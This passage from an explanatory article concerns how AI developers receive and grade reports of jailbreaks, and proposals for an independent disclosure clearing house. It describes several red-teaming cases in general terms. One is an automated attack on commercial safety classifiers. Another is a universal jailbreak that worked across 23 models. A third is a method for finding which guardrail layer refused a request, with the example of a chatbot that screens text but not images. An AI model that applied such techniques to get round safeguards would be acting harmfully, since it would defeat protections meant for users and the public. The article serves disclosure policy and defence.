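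Anthropic also promised the government that it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and take part in a federal clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which was created by an executive order in June.

### Proposals for reform

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be able to inform governments and other affected developers.
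- Developers should publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an expert to apply it. A researcher who disagrees with a grade should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with each other, and publish how much they share.

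The two biology bounties already accept applications all year, so the remaining gap is mainly in the harms they cover. Developers can also share such information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose information-sharing agreement covers members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some years ago, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had already called for a process for developers to disclose significant risks and remedies to each other.

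Public grading would help even well-connected testers. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers and tests models for several before release. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't promise to act. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. If they published how often they overruled an independent grader, outsiders could see whether they routinely downgraded jailbreaks.

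In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house independent of any developer. A researcher would send it one report. Its staff would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited time for fixes, they would pay the researcher a reward from a fund financed by developers, help the researcher publish, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix.

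The precedent for a jailbreak clearing house is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Such a coordinator can prevent one company from suppressing a finding that affects many others. But a jailbreak clearing house would collect working attacks on many models in one place, so its security would have to be at least as good as the developers' own.

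CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this work. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorise publication. Such a process might have provided better evidence before the Fable 5 order. But it would also let the government decide what outsiders learn about why it restricted a model, and researchers in other countries might be reluctant to depend on it.

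A small part of the clearing house already exists. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI vulnerabilities. It passes each report straight to CERT/CC, which can then coordinate the response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool but describe it as early-stage. It can deliver a report to a developer, who still decides whether to respond.

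Developers' main objection to treating jailbreaks like software flaws is that they can't fix jailbreaks in the same way. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 rules for its first bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google has similarly argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report partly supports them. The company had a fix within 18 days of the government's order, but it covered only one technique and caused more false alarms. The objection is therefore a good reason for a developer not to promise a permanent fix, but it doesn't justify refusing the report, especially since OpenAI now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology.

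### How researchers release findings in practice

Some researchers arrange disclosure directly with the affected companies. UK AISI shared its results on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on commercial classifiers, with Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing them, and both companies developed countermeasures. The institute then published an explanation of the method and its success rates, but withheld some details of the algorithm, the code and the text strings that had worked against the companies' systems.

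Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. But if the researchers had submitted it under the bounty's current terms, they would have needed Anthropic's consent to publish anything about it, even after a fix. The institute could get better terms than most independent researchers because it is a government body with an established relationship with both companies.

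Barton-Cooper had a harder time with disclosure. The jailbreak began as part of a training-data generator that Barton-Cooper had planned to release publicly. In September 2025, a few hours of changes turned it into a universal jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. Barton-Cooper then tried to reach each affected developer, partly through personal contacts. Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable.

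The public account that followed leaves out the prompt and how its parts fit together. It names the general techniques, all of which other researchers had already published, and reports how well the jailbreak worked on 23 models. AI safety institutes and affected developers can request a fuller version.

The public can learn from those results which companies have weak safeguards, but attackers can also use them to choose which models to try. MLCommons withheld each model's results by category of harm, whereas Barton-Cooper's account gives this breakdown for each model. Some developers had still not fixed the jailbreak after many months, which strengthened the case for public pressure but also made the information more useful to attackers.

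### Where a reconnaissance method fits

A method for identifying which layer refused a request, such as Hackett and Garraghan's, doesn't fit well into any of the developers' channels. The biology bounties pay for answers to harmful questions, which the method doesn't produce. Anthropic's open programme is for cyber jailbreaks, and the method isn't one. It would presumably score 0 for capability gain on the draft severity scale, because identifying a filter doesn't give anyone a new way to attack a computer. It would then be rated informational, even if it made many later jailbreaks easier to find.

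OpenAI's public safety bounty considers some other flaws case by case, if they offer a direct path to harming users and the company can take specific steps to fix them. Identifying a system's defences may not meet these conditions, because it leads to harm only through a later attack and can only be partly prevented. A developer could also reply that there is nothing to report. For example, Anthropic deliberately tells API customers when a classifier has blocked a request, so a researcher who can detect this has found documented behaviour.

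Joining a bounty could make publication harder. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing details of its classifiers without permission. It isn't clear how this applies to facts that a participant worked out independently or that appear in the company's public documentation. Someone who plans to publish research on refusals would need to settle this before signing.

Disclosure is also harder when a flaw affects many organisations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security flaws, asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' systems to report it to each company separately. Hackett and Garraghan tested nine guardrails and three models, which could mean up to 12 suppliers, and many more businesses may have built products on them. If each of 12 suppliers independently had an 80% chance of dealing with a report within 90 days, the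 chance that all 12 would do so would be about 7%, so a researcher who waited for all of them would probably wait much longer.

CERT/CC, or a similar clearing house, would suit such a method better because one report could reach all the suppliers. It would have to set a fixed publication date, since a complete fix might never come. A few weeks might be enough for suppliers to check what their refusals reveal and decide whether to change anything. A longer delay would be hard to justify, because attackers could probably work out the method themselves.

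A weakness that a tester finds in a particular product by using the method is easier to handle, because the people responsible can confirm it, repair it and test the repair. Suppose the tester finds that a company's chatbot checks text but not pictures for harmful requests. The tester should tell both the business that runs the chatbot and the supplier of its guardrail, so that the business can turn off picture uploads immediately while the supplier works on a fix.
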